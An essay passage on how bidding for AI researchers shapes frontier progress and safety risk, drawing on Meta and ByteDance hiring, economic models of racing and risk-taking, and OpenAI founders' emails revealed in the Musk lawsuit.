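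Money and chips alone hadn't been enough, because Meta had plenty of both when it built Llama 4. Meta also said it had spent the nine months before Muse Spark rebuilding its pretraining methods, and that the new methods got far more out of each unit of computing. The rebuilding began around the time the expensive recruits arrived, which is what one would expect if they knew better ways to pretrain models.

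However, Meta also reorganised its AI work and cut more than 600 AI jobs in October 2025. Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, reports that it trained the Wonder models in a new gigawatt-scale data centre. Nobody knows how good its models would have been with the new chips and the old staff. Williams (2026), in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*, suspected that Muse Spark's benchmark scores overstated how useful it was, and doubted that money could buy a team skilled at post-training, the stage that shapes how a model behaves. Muse Spark trailed well behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on a test of realistic work tasks.

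Hiring probably sped Meta up by many months, though how much of its progress came from the recruits is a guess. There is much less evidence that hiring advanced the frontier. Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, the day before Meta released Muse Spark, and six months later Meta was matching the leaders but not passing them. As in the example of A and B, the follower caught up, and the best model in the world would probably have arrived at about the same time without the hiring.

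The clearest claim about the effect of a single hire comes from China. In the second half of 2024, ByteDance hired Zhou Chang, who had led Alibaba's pretraining of multimodal models, which handle images and video as well as text. 华尔街见闻 says that Zhou quickly helped ByteDance make a breakthrough in this area, and that the work became the basis of Seedance, ByteDance's successful video model. The same report says that Cheng Ye'an, who had been a core contributor to two models at Zhipu, joined Moonshot AI in 2026 and worked mainly on training its K3 model to write code as an agent, which was one of Zhipu's strengths.

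These stories fit better than Meta's with the idea that know-how moves with people, because the skill that appeared at the new company was the one the person had practised at the old one. But they come from inside an industry that tends to credit individuals. ByteDance may have hired Zhou because it had already decided to spend heavily on video, in which case it would probably have built a good video model anyway. Singh and Agrawal warn about the same problem in patent studies.

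Some know-how reaches rivals even when they don't hire anyone. According to 华尔街见闻, technical details leak most often in job interviews, where some candidates quietly describe how their current team does things. Apple is suing OpenAI over similar allegations about job candidates.

Companies also plan for the disruption of losing researchers, and sometimes try to cause it at a competitor. A ByteDance employee said that the company keeps two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so that one can take over if a rival hires the whole of the other. This ties up scarce researchers in duplicate work. Someone at another large company described its list of the ten most important people at a competitor. The company tries to hire each of them, and if they refuse, it encourages them to found start-ups and offers to find investors. Either outcome weakens the competitor, so the plan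 makes sense even if the company learns nothing from the people it hires.

### Labs founded by people who left

Researchers can also use what they know to start a company. The most successful example is Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and several colleagues founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. By October 2026, Lambert was ranking Anthropic's best model first. OpenAI kept what it had learned while they were there, so their departure added a frontier developer.

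Anthropic is also the best evidence that departures can speed up frontier AI development. Investors gave it money and chips, and some of that money might never have gone into AI otherwise. It now sets the pace itself. But its founders would presumably have done good work at OpenAI too, with OpenAI's chips, and investors might have put more into OpenAI instead. Anthropic's success shows that a new lab can erase the lead of the lab its founders left within about five years, but its effect on overall progress is much harder to judge.

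Other labs founded by former OpenAI leaders have had trouble keeping their own founders. Safe Superintelligence, started by former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, lost its chief executive to Meta in 2025. Thinking Machines Lab, started by former technology chief Mira Murati, lost four of its co-founders within a year. The fourth, Lilian Weng, said in 2026 that being a co-founder was harming her health. Days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on using AI to improve AI.

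When a new lab's founders leave OpenAI, know-how spreads to one more company. If the lab breaks up and they join OpenAI or Meta a year or two later, this can undo part of that effect, because they bring what they knew and what they have learned since. Weng's return to OpenAI could speed up frontier AI development directly, because the company is near the front and she will be working on making research faster.

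Part of the reason founders go back may be that they want more computing power. In China, experience managing a lot of chips is enough to attract investors. Liu Yu, a former research director at SenseTime, had used more than 4,000 chips to train models in 2024, when experience with even 1,000 was rare. When he left to start a company, so many investors approached him that he turned most of them away. But even with investors' money, a new lab can buy chips only gradually, and it has to compete for them with companies that already have hundreds of thousands.

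### Do people or chips limit progress?

Hiring matters much less if progress is limited mainly by computing power. Researchers have to test new ideas at scale, and a lab with no spare computing power can't do that however many people it hires. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that the size of this bottleneck "is not publicly established".

Comparing the labs suggests that progress depends on more than computing power. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Anthropic used computing power equal to 1.19 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, while OpenAI used 1.74 million and Google DeepMind 1.58 million. Yet ten months later, Anthropic had the top-ranked model. The comparison is rough because the estimates include chips that serve customers, and because Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing faster than OpenAI's.

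Economists ask whether a lab with fewer chips can make up for it with more or better researchers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study how the labs' mix of chips and staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to staff. In their basic model, a 1% rise in the price of staff relative to chips led labs to use about 2.6% more computing per employee. An elasticity of substitution this high means that labs can replace either one with the other fairly easily.

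Their other model counts experiments near the size of the largest AI models instead of raw computing power. These experiments get more expensive as AI models grow. The estimated elasticity is then about zero, which means that labs need people and experiments in fixed proportions and that extra staff add nothing without extra chips. The two models therefore lead to opposite conclusions from the same 27 yearly observations.

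The data can't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for spending on research computing, so they assumed that every lab spent one dollar on it for every three on training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development computing went to the final training runs of released models, with nearly nine dollars going to experiments and other work for each dollar on final runs. The two studies may define research and training differently, and an error that stayed the same every year wouldn't affect the elasticity. But if the ratio changed as the labs grew, Whitfill and Wu's estimates could be badly wrong.

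If a lab divides its budget sensibly, we can also estimate how much it gains from having more researchers by looking at the share it spends on them. With a share of one-third, 10% more researchers would produce about 3.3% more research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that salaries were around a third of the cost of developing models. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent $2.9 billion on staff and $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025, which would make staff 41% of the two together. The share for researchers alone would be lower, because the staff figure includes all other employees.

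By this measure, a lab with 1,000 researchers that hires one more gets 0.1% more researchers but only about 0.03% more research. If star researchers are worth what companies pay for them, it must be because of what they know or how well they choose experiments, which these averages don't capture. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly says that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

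Know-how also helps a lab get more out of its chips, so hiring people can partly substitute for buying more chips. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax and Z.ai, the company behind Zhipu's models, spent only 23% and 12%, respectively, of their research and development computing on final runs. Most of the rest went on experiments to find out what to do. Suppose a follower has a budget of $1 billion and plans to spend $850 million of it on these experiments. If a recruit from the leading lab can rule out a third of them, the follower saves about $280 million, which it can use to train a bigger model.

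Followers can learn some of this without hiring anyone, by reading papers, hearing rumours and training their own models on the leaders' answers. Denain and Wu mention that, according to Anthropic, MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for such training. Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share of their computing on final training runs, since they could skip more experiments. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was similar to OpenAI's, so data from these three companies isn't enough to show how much followers save.

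This helps explain why hiring seems to have done more for Meta and ByteDance than for some start-ups. Both companies had large amounts of computing power and needed people who knew how to use it. A start-up full of former OpenAI researchers has the expertise but lacks the computing power. If this is right, hiring speeds up a company that is behind most when it already has the computing power, which limits the effect to a small number of companies.

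Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could get better evidence by randomly varying how much staff and computing power each team receives, then comparing the teams' progress. An easier option would be to ask managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. No lab has published results from such an experiment or survey.

The answer may change soon because AI models are getting better at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 24 human experts and 20 AI models on the same research problems, with the same limited computing power and the same AI assistant to write the code. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert on each problem to reach the same result, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as the average expert. The problems were small and gave quick feedback,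 so the result doesn't carry over directly to a frontier training run. The test was also easier than inventing a new training method, which models had done badly at. But Anthropic sells access to Opus 5.5, so a follower can already rent some of the judgment it used to have to hire, though not a researcher's memory of which expensive experiments failed at the leading lab.

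## How could bidding for staff lead companies to take more risk?

Economic models give several reasons why a company might cut testing to stay ahead when its lead shrinks. In some models, competition for staff distorts the choices people make inside each company. In others, companies race because the first to build a very powerful AI system would win a valuable prize, and they bid for researchers to help them win. If the prize is the main cause of the race, high pay is mostly a symptom, and limiting pay would leave companies as eager to win as before.

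### Leaving before the risk shows

In *Seeking Alpha*, Acharya, Pagano and Volpin (2012) argued that the ease with which bankers could change jobs was a deeper problem than the bonuses many people blamed for encouraging recklessness after the financial crisis of 2007–09. In one example, a trader sets up a "carry trade", which earns a steady income at first but may cause large losses later. If the trader leaves in the meantime, nobody finds out whether the early profits came from skill or were just the reward for taking a risk. Their plain-language summary, *Excess Risk Taking and Competition for Managerial Talent*, cites a finding that 70% of top American executives in 1940–67 had spent their whole career at one company, compared with 30% in 1990–2003.

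In their model, some managers are good and others weak, but at the start nobody, including the managers, knows which. Each project lasts two periods. A safe project earns a modest amount whoever runs it. A risky project earns more in the first period, but makes a loss in the second if the manager is weak. The employer therefore learns how good a manager is only if she stays for both periods. If she leaves after one, the employer sells the project and nobody connects any later loss with her.

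Suppose, as a made-up example, that a safe project earns 4, while a risky one earns 10 under a good manager but only 2 under a weak one, after subtracting the loss. Half of managers are good, so a risky project under a manager of unknown quality earns 6 on average, more than a safe one, and everyone starts with risky projects. Each manager starts 12 projects in her career, including two before the results of the first are known.

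If managers can't change employers, the company soon learns who is weak and moves them to safe projects. The last ten projects then earn an average of 7 each, halfway between 10 and 4. Over a career, the average manager earns the company 82 (two projects at 6 and ten at 7), so the company can promise everyone 82 in advance. Good managers subsidise weak ones, which suits new managers because they don't know whether they are good or weak.

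This arrangement breaks down once rivals can hire managers away. A manager who has proved good is worth 100 to a rival over her last ten projects, so she leaves, even if her old employer withholds everything she has earned so far. Without the good managers, the employer can't afford to pay weak ones 82. Good managers end up with 112 over their careers and weak ones with 52.

A new manager who dislikes risk can protect herself by changing employers before each project's results come in. If she does this for as long as she can, her quality stays unknown, she earns 6 from every project, and she is certain to finish with 72. That is less than the average of 82, but she no longer risks finishing with 52. Most people would move fewer times. Each extra move lowers her final wealth by 4 if she is good and raises it by 2 if she is weak. While they keep moving, weak managers run risky projects that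 earn 2 instead of safe ones that earn 4.

At an AI company, the manager might lead part of a training run. She picks a method that raises the new model's test scores but may cause a fault that appears only after a year of use. By then she works for a rival, which hired her because of the scores.

This mechanism probably affects junior researchers more than famous ones. Acharya and colleagues call it critical that managers don't know their own ability. If they knew, good managers would stay to prove themselves, and weak ones would gain nothing by moving, because employers would guess why they had moved. Senior AI researchers probably know roughly how good they are. Their field is also small enough for a new employer to ask around, and companies that keep lists of a competitor's ten most important people presumably know who did what. Employers would find it much harder to tell how much credit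 or blame a recent graduate deserves for a project with 200 people. The model also predicts that junior managers move more, because they have more future pay at stake.

For the same reason, people with short careers ahead of them have less to gain by moving. In the example, an employer could keep all its managers by withholding their pay until the end, as long as careers lasted no more than six projects. A researcher who expects AI to take over the work in two years is in a similar position. If many researchers expect this, the model implies less job-hopping and less of this kind of risk.

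Acharya and colleagues show how job moves could lead to excessive risk, even when every employer would prefer to avoid it. They suggest testing whether financial companies with more mobile staff take more risk, but they do not run that test in their paper.

### Paying for visible work

Competition can also change what companies reward. In Bénabou and Tirole (2015), in *Bonus Culture*, each worker divides her effort between two tasks. Her employer can measure one of them, such as sales or short-term revenue. It can't measure the other, such as long-term investment or teamwork, so she does that one only because she cares about it. More effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring. The worker chooses her efforts to maximise

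*va + (θ + b)y + z − C(a, b)*

where *a* is her effort on the unmeasured task, *v* is how much she cares about it, *b* is her effort on the measured task, *θ* is her talent for it, *y* is the bonus per unit of measured output, *z* is her fixed salary and *C* is the cost of the effort to her. When the bonus *y* goes up, *b* rises and *a* falls. A sensible employer that values both tasks therefore keeps the bonus moderate.

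Competition makes this difficult because employers can't see talent directly, and bonuses attract talented people. For example, suppose a strong researcher produces eight measurable improvements to a model each year and an ordinary one produces four. Each improvement is worth $200,000 to a lab, and each researcher also does $200,000 of routine work, so the strong researcher is worth $1.8 million and the ordinary one $1 million. If a lab has equal numbers of both and can't tell them apart when it hires, it pays everyone a flat $1.4 million.

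A rival then offers $500,000 plus $150,000 per improvement. Strong researchers would earn $1.7 million there and ordinary ones $1.1 million, so only the strong ones leave. The first lab is now paying $1.4 million to researchers whose work is worth $1 million, so it cuts the flat salary to $1 million. Ordinary researchers would now earn more at the rival. To keep them away, the rival has to rely even more on bonuses. It offers $200,000 plus $190,000 per improvement, which pays strong researchers $1.72 million and ordinary ones $960,000.

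A strong researcher needs about six and a half weeks for each improvement. If she spends that time looking for hidden faults in the model instead, she loses $190,000. If the lab values that search at $300,000, it would also be better off if she did it. But it can't see how carefully she looks, and if it cut the bonus and raised the salary, ordinary researchers would apply. So competition can push the most talented people away from safety work even at a lab that wants it done. Outsiders who would benefit from safer models also lose, and Bénabou and Tirole show that such effects strengthen their conclusion.

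In this model, society does best with a moderate amount of competition for staff. Too much competition makes bonuses too large, but an employer with no rivals gives less productive workers too small a bonus, because this lets it pay the talented ones less. Competition among AI labs may well be above the best level, but nobody has measured what that level is.

The argument is somewhat weaker for AI labs because much of their researchers' pay is in shares. One more improvement to a model barely changes the share price, so shares don't reward visible work the way a $190,000 bonus would. But new share grants, promotions and offers from rivals can still depend on a researcher's record. Someone known for a successful model will probably get better offers than someone who quietly prevented a failure, so reputation could have much the same effect as the bonus.

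Much also depends on how hard safety work is to measure. Bénabou and Tirole extend their model to a case in which employers can measure both tasks, but imprecisely. Competition then leads employers to reward both tasks too strongly, and it favours the task that is easier to measure and shows more clearly who is talented. If labs could reliably score safety work, and the best researchers stood out at it, competition for staff could increase the effort put into it. A researcher can already build a reputation by finding a way to detect deception in models, but it is much harder to get credit for recommending a delay to a release that might have been fine anyway.

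Companies may also take on riskier business to attract staff. Bénabou and Tirole quote Desai's account of how investment banks began losing their best people to hedge funds. The banks expanded into trading with their own money, partly to pursue a business opportunity and partly to compete for talent. Such trading grew from less than 20% of major investment banks' revenue in 1998 to 45% in 2006. An AI company that preferred to stay behind the frontier might face similar pressure if the researchers it wanted would only work on the largest models.

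### Splitting researchers among more companies

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides its limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that the new system causes a catastrophe but slows the company down. They find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, more of the pool goes to speed.

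A fixed pool is a strong assumption about money, because investors can add more. It is more realistic for experienced researchers, who take years to train.

A toy example, much simpler than their model, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose *n* equal companies each put a share *x* of their staff on speed and the rest on safety. A company's chance of winning is its own speed share divided by the total for all companies. If it wins, it avoids disaster with chance 1 − *x*, and a win that ends in disaster is worth nothing. If the rivals' speed shares add up to *Y*, each company chooses *x* to maximise

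*[x/(x + Y)] × (1 − x)*

Setting the derivative to zero gives *Y − 2xY − x² = 0*. When all the companies make the same choice, *Y* equals (*n* − 1)*x*, and the solution is

*x = (n − 1)/(2n − 1)*

With two companies, each puts one-third of its staff on speed. Each wins half the time and avoids disaster two-thirds of the time, so its chance of winning without a disaster is 33%. If one company raised its speed share to one-half while the other stayed at one-third, it would win 60% of the time but avoid disaster only half the time, lowering that chance to 30%. If it instead cut its share to one-fifth, it would win 37.5% of the time and avoid disaster 80% of the time, which also gives 30%. Neither company can do better by changing its share alone.

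Both companies would do better if they agreed to slow down. If each put 10% of its staff on speed, each would have a 45% chance of a successful win. But either company could then raise its share to 20%, win two-thirds of the time, and have a 53% chance of a successful win. Each therefore has a reason to break the agreement, even though both would be worse off if they both did.

The table applies the formula to a pool of 900 researchers.

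| Number of companies | Share on speed (also the chance of disaster) | Researchers on speed | Researchers on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 300 | 600 |
| 3 | 40% | 360 | 540 |
| 4 | 43% | 386 | 514 |
| 5 | 44% | 400 | 500 |
| 10 | 47% | 426 | 474 |

Suppose two labs have 450 researchers each, and 150 people leave each lab to found a third. The total number of researchers stays the same, but 60 of them move from working on safety to working on speed, and the chance of disaster rises from 33% to 40%. The founders may have left to be more careful, but in this example their lab makes the same choice as the others once it has to compete. A move from one existing lab to another doesn't change the number of companies, so it doesn't change the result.

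The third company adds almost seven percentage points to the chance of disaster, while the fifth adds less than two. The speed share stays below half however many companies join. If the example is roughly right, new labs increased the danger most when there were very few labs.

These numbers depend heavily on how much speed affects who wins. If the odds of winning rose with the square of the speed share, so that small differences counted for more, two companies would each put half their staff on speed, and three would each put 57%. If speed made almost no difference to who won, companies would put almost nobody on it, and new entrants wouldn't change that.

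The toy example also leaves out the harm that a winner's disaster does to the losers. Suppose that every company loses as much as the prize is worth if any of them causes a disaster. The speed share then falls to one-fifth with two companies and one-quarter with three. Companies are more careful when they share the danger, but adding a third still increases the risk.

### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

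If a disaster would be bad enough, companies may keep racing even when they expect winning to bring them a net loss. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size, the number of companies above which this happens. For example, suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it goes well, and that every company loses 200 in a disaster. If the chance of disaster is 30%, winning is worth 70 − 60 = 10 on average. If more companies join and the chance rises to 40%, winning is worth 60 − 80 = −20. In this example, the critical market size is the number of companies at which the chance of disaster passes one in three.

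When winning has an expected value of −20, every company would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it, a company that stays out has an expected value of −80, because it still has a 40% chance of losing 200 and no chance of the prize. It would therefore rather win at −20. As Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a catastrophe would affect companies whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model of investment timing, and calls the conditions in which companies race at an expected loss the "suicide region".

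In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more resources per company always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer if the market is below the critical size, but more dangerous if it is above. A likely reason is that below the critical size, winning is worth something, so a company spends part of any extra money or staff on safety to protect the prize. Above it, even winning is a loss, and companies race mainly to avoid the greater loss of a rival getting there first, which favours speed.

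Higher pay means each company can afford fewer researchers, which could also either help or harm safety. It might reduce safety work if there are only a few companies, but slow a race that everyone regrets if there are many. Nobody knows whether the industry is above or below the critical size, because that depends on how likely and how harmful a disaster would be.

### Why more rivals might also make companies careful

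Polborn, who co-developed that model, had earlier found in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) that the danger can be greatest with two companies. In that paper, each company decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful but also more likely to cause a catastrophe that destroys everyone. A single company is the safest. Adding a second makes both reckless, but further rivals tend to make everyone more careful, at least if the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe.

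This happens because a small advantage adds less to a company's chance of winning when it has many rivals. If a company makes its technology 10% stronger, its chance of beating one equal rival rises from 50% to about 52.4%. Against nine equal rivals, its chance rises only from 10% to about 10.9%. But the added chance that the company destroys itself is the same in both cases.

The two approaches differ mainly in whose system can cause a disaster. In the toy example, only the winner's can. A company with many rivals takes more shortcuts because it will probably lose, in which case its shortcuts probably won't matter. In Polborn's model, the most reckless company can destroy everyone whether or not it would have won. Polborn's model seems closer to the present market, in which several labs have powerful models in use at once. The toy example fits better if one lab eventually pulls so far ahead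 that only its system matters.

Companies can also be too slow to release a new system. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes two companies that each decide whether to release an AI system immediately or test it further. A company that releases first gains a larger share of the market, which can lead both to release too early. But if their systems are similar, each can learn from the other's release whether its own is safe. When private testing is unreliable, both may then wait too long, hoping the other will take the risk. Hiring from a competitor could strengthen the temptation to wait, since the new employee may know what went wrong there.

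Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that companies competing to sell products built on another company's model generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The company that supplies the model may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its spending. Frontier labs often supply models in this way, so these results aren't very reassuring about them.

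### How much of the racing comes from the prize?

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* tries to separate two reasons why labs develop AI faster than they would if they all followed a common rule. First, each lab wants to beat the others to a commercial prize. Second, a catastrophe would wipe out every lab, but each counts only its own loss when deciding how fast to go. With three equal labs, each ignores two-thirds of the harm its speed does to the industry.

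Gan measures caution by the reduction in accumulated hazard (the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe) that a lab requires before it will accept an extra month of delay. Under a common rule, the industry accepts the delay if the hazard falls by at least 0.25 percentage points, which compensates for receiving profits later. A racing lab requires a fall of at least 8.3 points. It requires 0.5 points more because it ignores the other labs' losses, and 7.5 more because it fears losing the prize.

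With these hurdles, racing labs put 50% of their computing into making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule, they put in only 0.06%, and the chance is about 6%. If labs still ignored each other's losses but speed no longer helped them win the prize, the chance would be 12%, and 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule would close.

But the contest's share of the gap depends on which cause Gan removes first. If labs counted the whole industry's losses from their own research but still competed for the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 33%. Removing the contest after that closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the causes multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger acts as if every benefit of speed, including its better chance of winning, were three times as large. The average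 of the two estimates of the contest's share is 65%.

The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20% when he removes it second, an average of 44%. On average, then, more of the gap comes from labs ignoring each other's losses than from the contest.

These percentages come from a model, not from measurements of real labs. Gan assumed that racing labs put half of their computing into capability research, then calculated how strong the contest would have to be to make that their best choice. In the resulting contest, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The model leaves out the money that labs earn from customers during the race.

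Adding labs also raises the chance of catastrophe in Gan's main calculation, from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four. If each new lab brings its own danger instead of sharing a fixed total, individual labs may slow down as others join, as in Polborn's model. The total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated, because more labs could cause a catastrophe.

The labs in Gan's model have computers but no employees, so it can't be used to estimate how much bidding for staff adds to racing. But if the prize is as important as the higher estimates suggest, labs that agreed to stop outbidding each other for researchers would still want to win it, and they could spend the savings on chips.

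Some leaders of AI companies say they would prefer a slower race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two companies, once the danger is high enough, each wants to stop only if the other does. If a company is slow to find out that its rival has stopped, both may keep going until there is a disaster.

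Staff moving between companies might help here, because newly hired researchers and job candidates often know whether a rival's big project is still running. But faster news also makes it cheaper for each company to wait for the other to stop first.

### Where the comparison with banking breaks down

Acharya and colleagues, like Bénabou and Tirole, had bankers and executives in mind. AI differs from banking in ways that could make their conclusions understate or overstate the problem among AI companies.

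AI could do much more *external harm*, meaning harm to people outside the company. In Acharya and colleagues' model, the employer bears the loss from a weak manager's project, so it wants to prevent that loss. An AI company may have much less reason to prevent an accident that mostly harms outsiders. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the owners can lose at most the value of their company, so they count only $10 billion of it. Employees paid in shares have their losses limited in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have even less incentive to invest in safety when harm is delayed, spread over many people or hard to trace to its source.

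Gan's calculations include losses to the labs but not to anyone else, so the common rule in his model is the one that would suit the labs best. The public might want them to go even slower.

Banks can also learn from each other's failures. When a trading strategy causes large losses at one bank, others can see this and check their own strategies. An AI catastrophe severe enough to destroy the industry would leave no company to learn from it or to find out who had been careless.

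The managers in Acharya and colleagues' model worry only about their pay, but AI researchers may also fear what they are building. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 10%, and researchers who believe that know they could be among the victims. In the toy example, the speed share of two companies fell from one-third to one-fifth when a disaster made each of them lose something beyond the prize. Staff who fear a disaster could have a similar effect if they influence what their company does.

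Bénabou and Tirole's main model assumes that all workers care equally about the unmeasured task. Their result could reverse if the most talented AI researchers are also the ones who care most about safety. A lab could then attract them by giving them more time to work on safety, and competition for staff would make labs more careful.

But people can fear an outcome and still work towards it. Polborn recounts that leading physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, worried that an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would not go ahead if the chance of destroying the earth was more than about three in a million. Calculations put the chance slightly lower, and the physicists, who also believed they had a rival in Germany, continued their work. Polborn calls the precision of these figures "pure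 fantasy", since the main uncertainty was whether the physicists had used the right model.

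## Have AI companies made riskier choices because of it?

Economic models can explain how bidding for staff might lead AI companies to take more risk. To know whether it has, we have to look at decisions that companies actually made. A decision is good evidence if it meets three conditions:

1. It was riskier than another option the company realistically had.
2. Records show that competition for staff was one of the reasons for it.
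3. Customers, capital or national rivalry don't explain it equally well.

Suppose a lab cuts a safety test from two months to two weeks. An executive wrote at the time that four senior researchers would join a rival unless the model came out by March, but a $2 billion customer contract also depended on a March release. The contract weakens the evidence that competition for researchers caused the cut, because the lab might have cut the test even if none of its researchers could leave.

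Companies rarely publish the records that would settle such questions. More is known about OpenAI than about other labs because Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued it in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission, and the case brought out private emails, a diary and sworn testimony. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

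Witnesses on both sides had a lot at stake. According to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), Musk wanted $150 billion in damages to go to a charitable trust and the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. The founders' emails from 2015 to 2018 are better evidence of their reasons than the trial testimony, since they weren't writing for a jury.

### OpenAI's first offers

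In June 2015, Sam Altman sent Elon Musk an outline of the lab that became OpenAI. He proposed giving researchers a competitive salary and a stake in Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, so that their wealth wouldn't depend on what they built. He thought this would remove some of the conflict of interest. A researcher who held back a dangerous system for a year would lose little, because her shares would be in other companies.

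On December 11, 2015, two hours before OpenAI publicly launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that Google's DeepMind would make everyone "massive counteroffers" the next day to try to kill the project. Altman suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore counteroffers.

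These salaries were still low for the field. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, listed what competitors were paying. Google was paying $765,000 a year in cash and stock to a researcher he wanted to hire. Facebook was paying $800,000 to Andrew Tulloch, whom it would try to hire again as Meta in 2025, and had verbally offered someone else about $1.25 million. Musk told Brockman to raise the offers and do whatever it took, saying that otherwise DeepMind would beat them.

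The way a company pays its staff can affect risk, though higher pay isn't a risk in itself. OpenAI gave new staff a $125,000 bonus that could fall to zero or rise well above that amount after a performance review. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, bonuses of this kind draw effort away from work that is hard to measure. But the emails contain no sign that anyone at OpenAI neglected safety to earn one.

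One email comes closer to meeting all three conditions. In January 2016 a critic warned Musk that publishing all of OpenAI's work could make AI more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, but that for the time being he thought sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI had no customers at the time, and recruitment was the only reason he gave in that message for continuing to publish.

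But the founders also believed in openness on principle. Brockman told Musk two months later that giving away research was the best way to benefit the world in the short term. And the systems of 2016 were too weak for publishing them to do much harm. The evidence would be much stronger if a lab today published its training recipe and wrote down that it did so to attract researchers.

Recruiting also gave OpenAI a reason to hurry. Musk wrote in February 2016 that it needed a significant result within six to nine months so that "key talent around the world" would take notice. Sutskever answered that this would happen anyway because the team was so good. Neither proposed skipping a precaution to achieve it.

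### From nonprofit to capped profit

By the summer of 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit company, and Sutskever had changed his mind about what OpenAI needed most. In February 2016 he had written that powerful ideas came from top people and that big computing clusters mattered less. In June 2017 he wrote that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. A month later he wanted to expand the cluster from 600 chips to 5,000, and the staff from 55 people to 200 by January 2020.

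The bigger cluster would cost up to $18 million over the next year. If all 55 employees had earned the $300,000 in salary and bonus that Brockman was offering new researchers in 2016, payroll would have been $16.5 million, about as much as the cluster. But by the end of August 2017, Brockman and Sutskever thought the data centre alone would cost $100 million, enough to pay 333 researchers at that rate for a year, or about six times as many people as OpenAI employed.

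Pay was still a problem in January 2018, when Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only" over compensation. Musk had added to the losses himself. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that he helped recruit Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI scientist, to Tesla, and that OpenAI's lawyer accused him of pursuing its top researchers while he sat on its board.

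The founders couldn't agree on who would control a for-profit company, and Musk left the board in early 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. It said it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, supercomputers, and "attracting and retaining talented people". Investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed limit, set at 100 times the investment for the first investors, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit.

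At the trial, the founders emphasised different reasons for wanting a for-profit. Altman testified that it was the only way to raise enough money (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Sutskever testified that he realised in August 2017, after OpenAI's software beat an elite player at a video game, that further progress would take "a big computer" (Piedmont Exedra, *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership*, 2026). Brockman said that a for-profit could both attract investors and give employees a stake in its success (Local News Matters). Ruwitch likewise says that the founders wanted to attract top talent as well as raise money (*OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026).

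Musk's lawyers argued that the founders wanted to get rich. Brockman had asked in his diary in 2017, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" He put no money into OpenAI, and his stake is now worth close to $30 billion. He told the court that a billion dollars would have made all the work worthwhile.

OpenAI would almost certainly have taken in investors even if every researcher had promised to stay for $175,000 a year, because it would still have needed a very large computer. Microsoft's investments alone eventually came to $13 billion.

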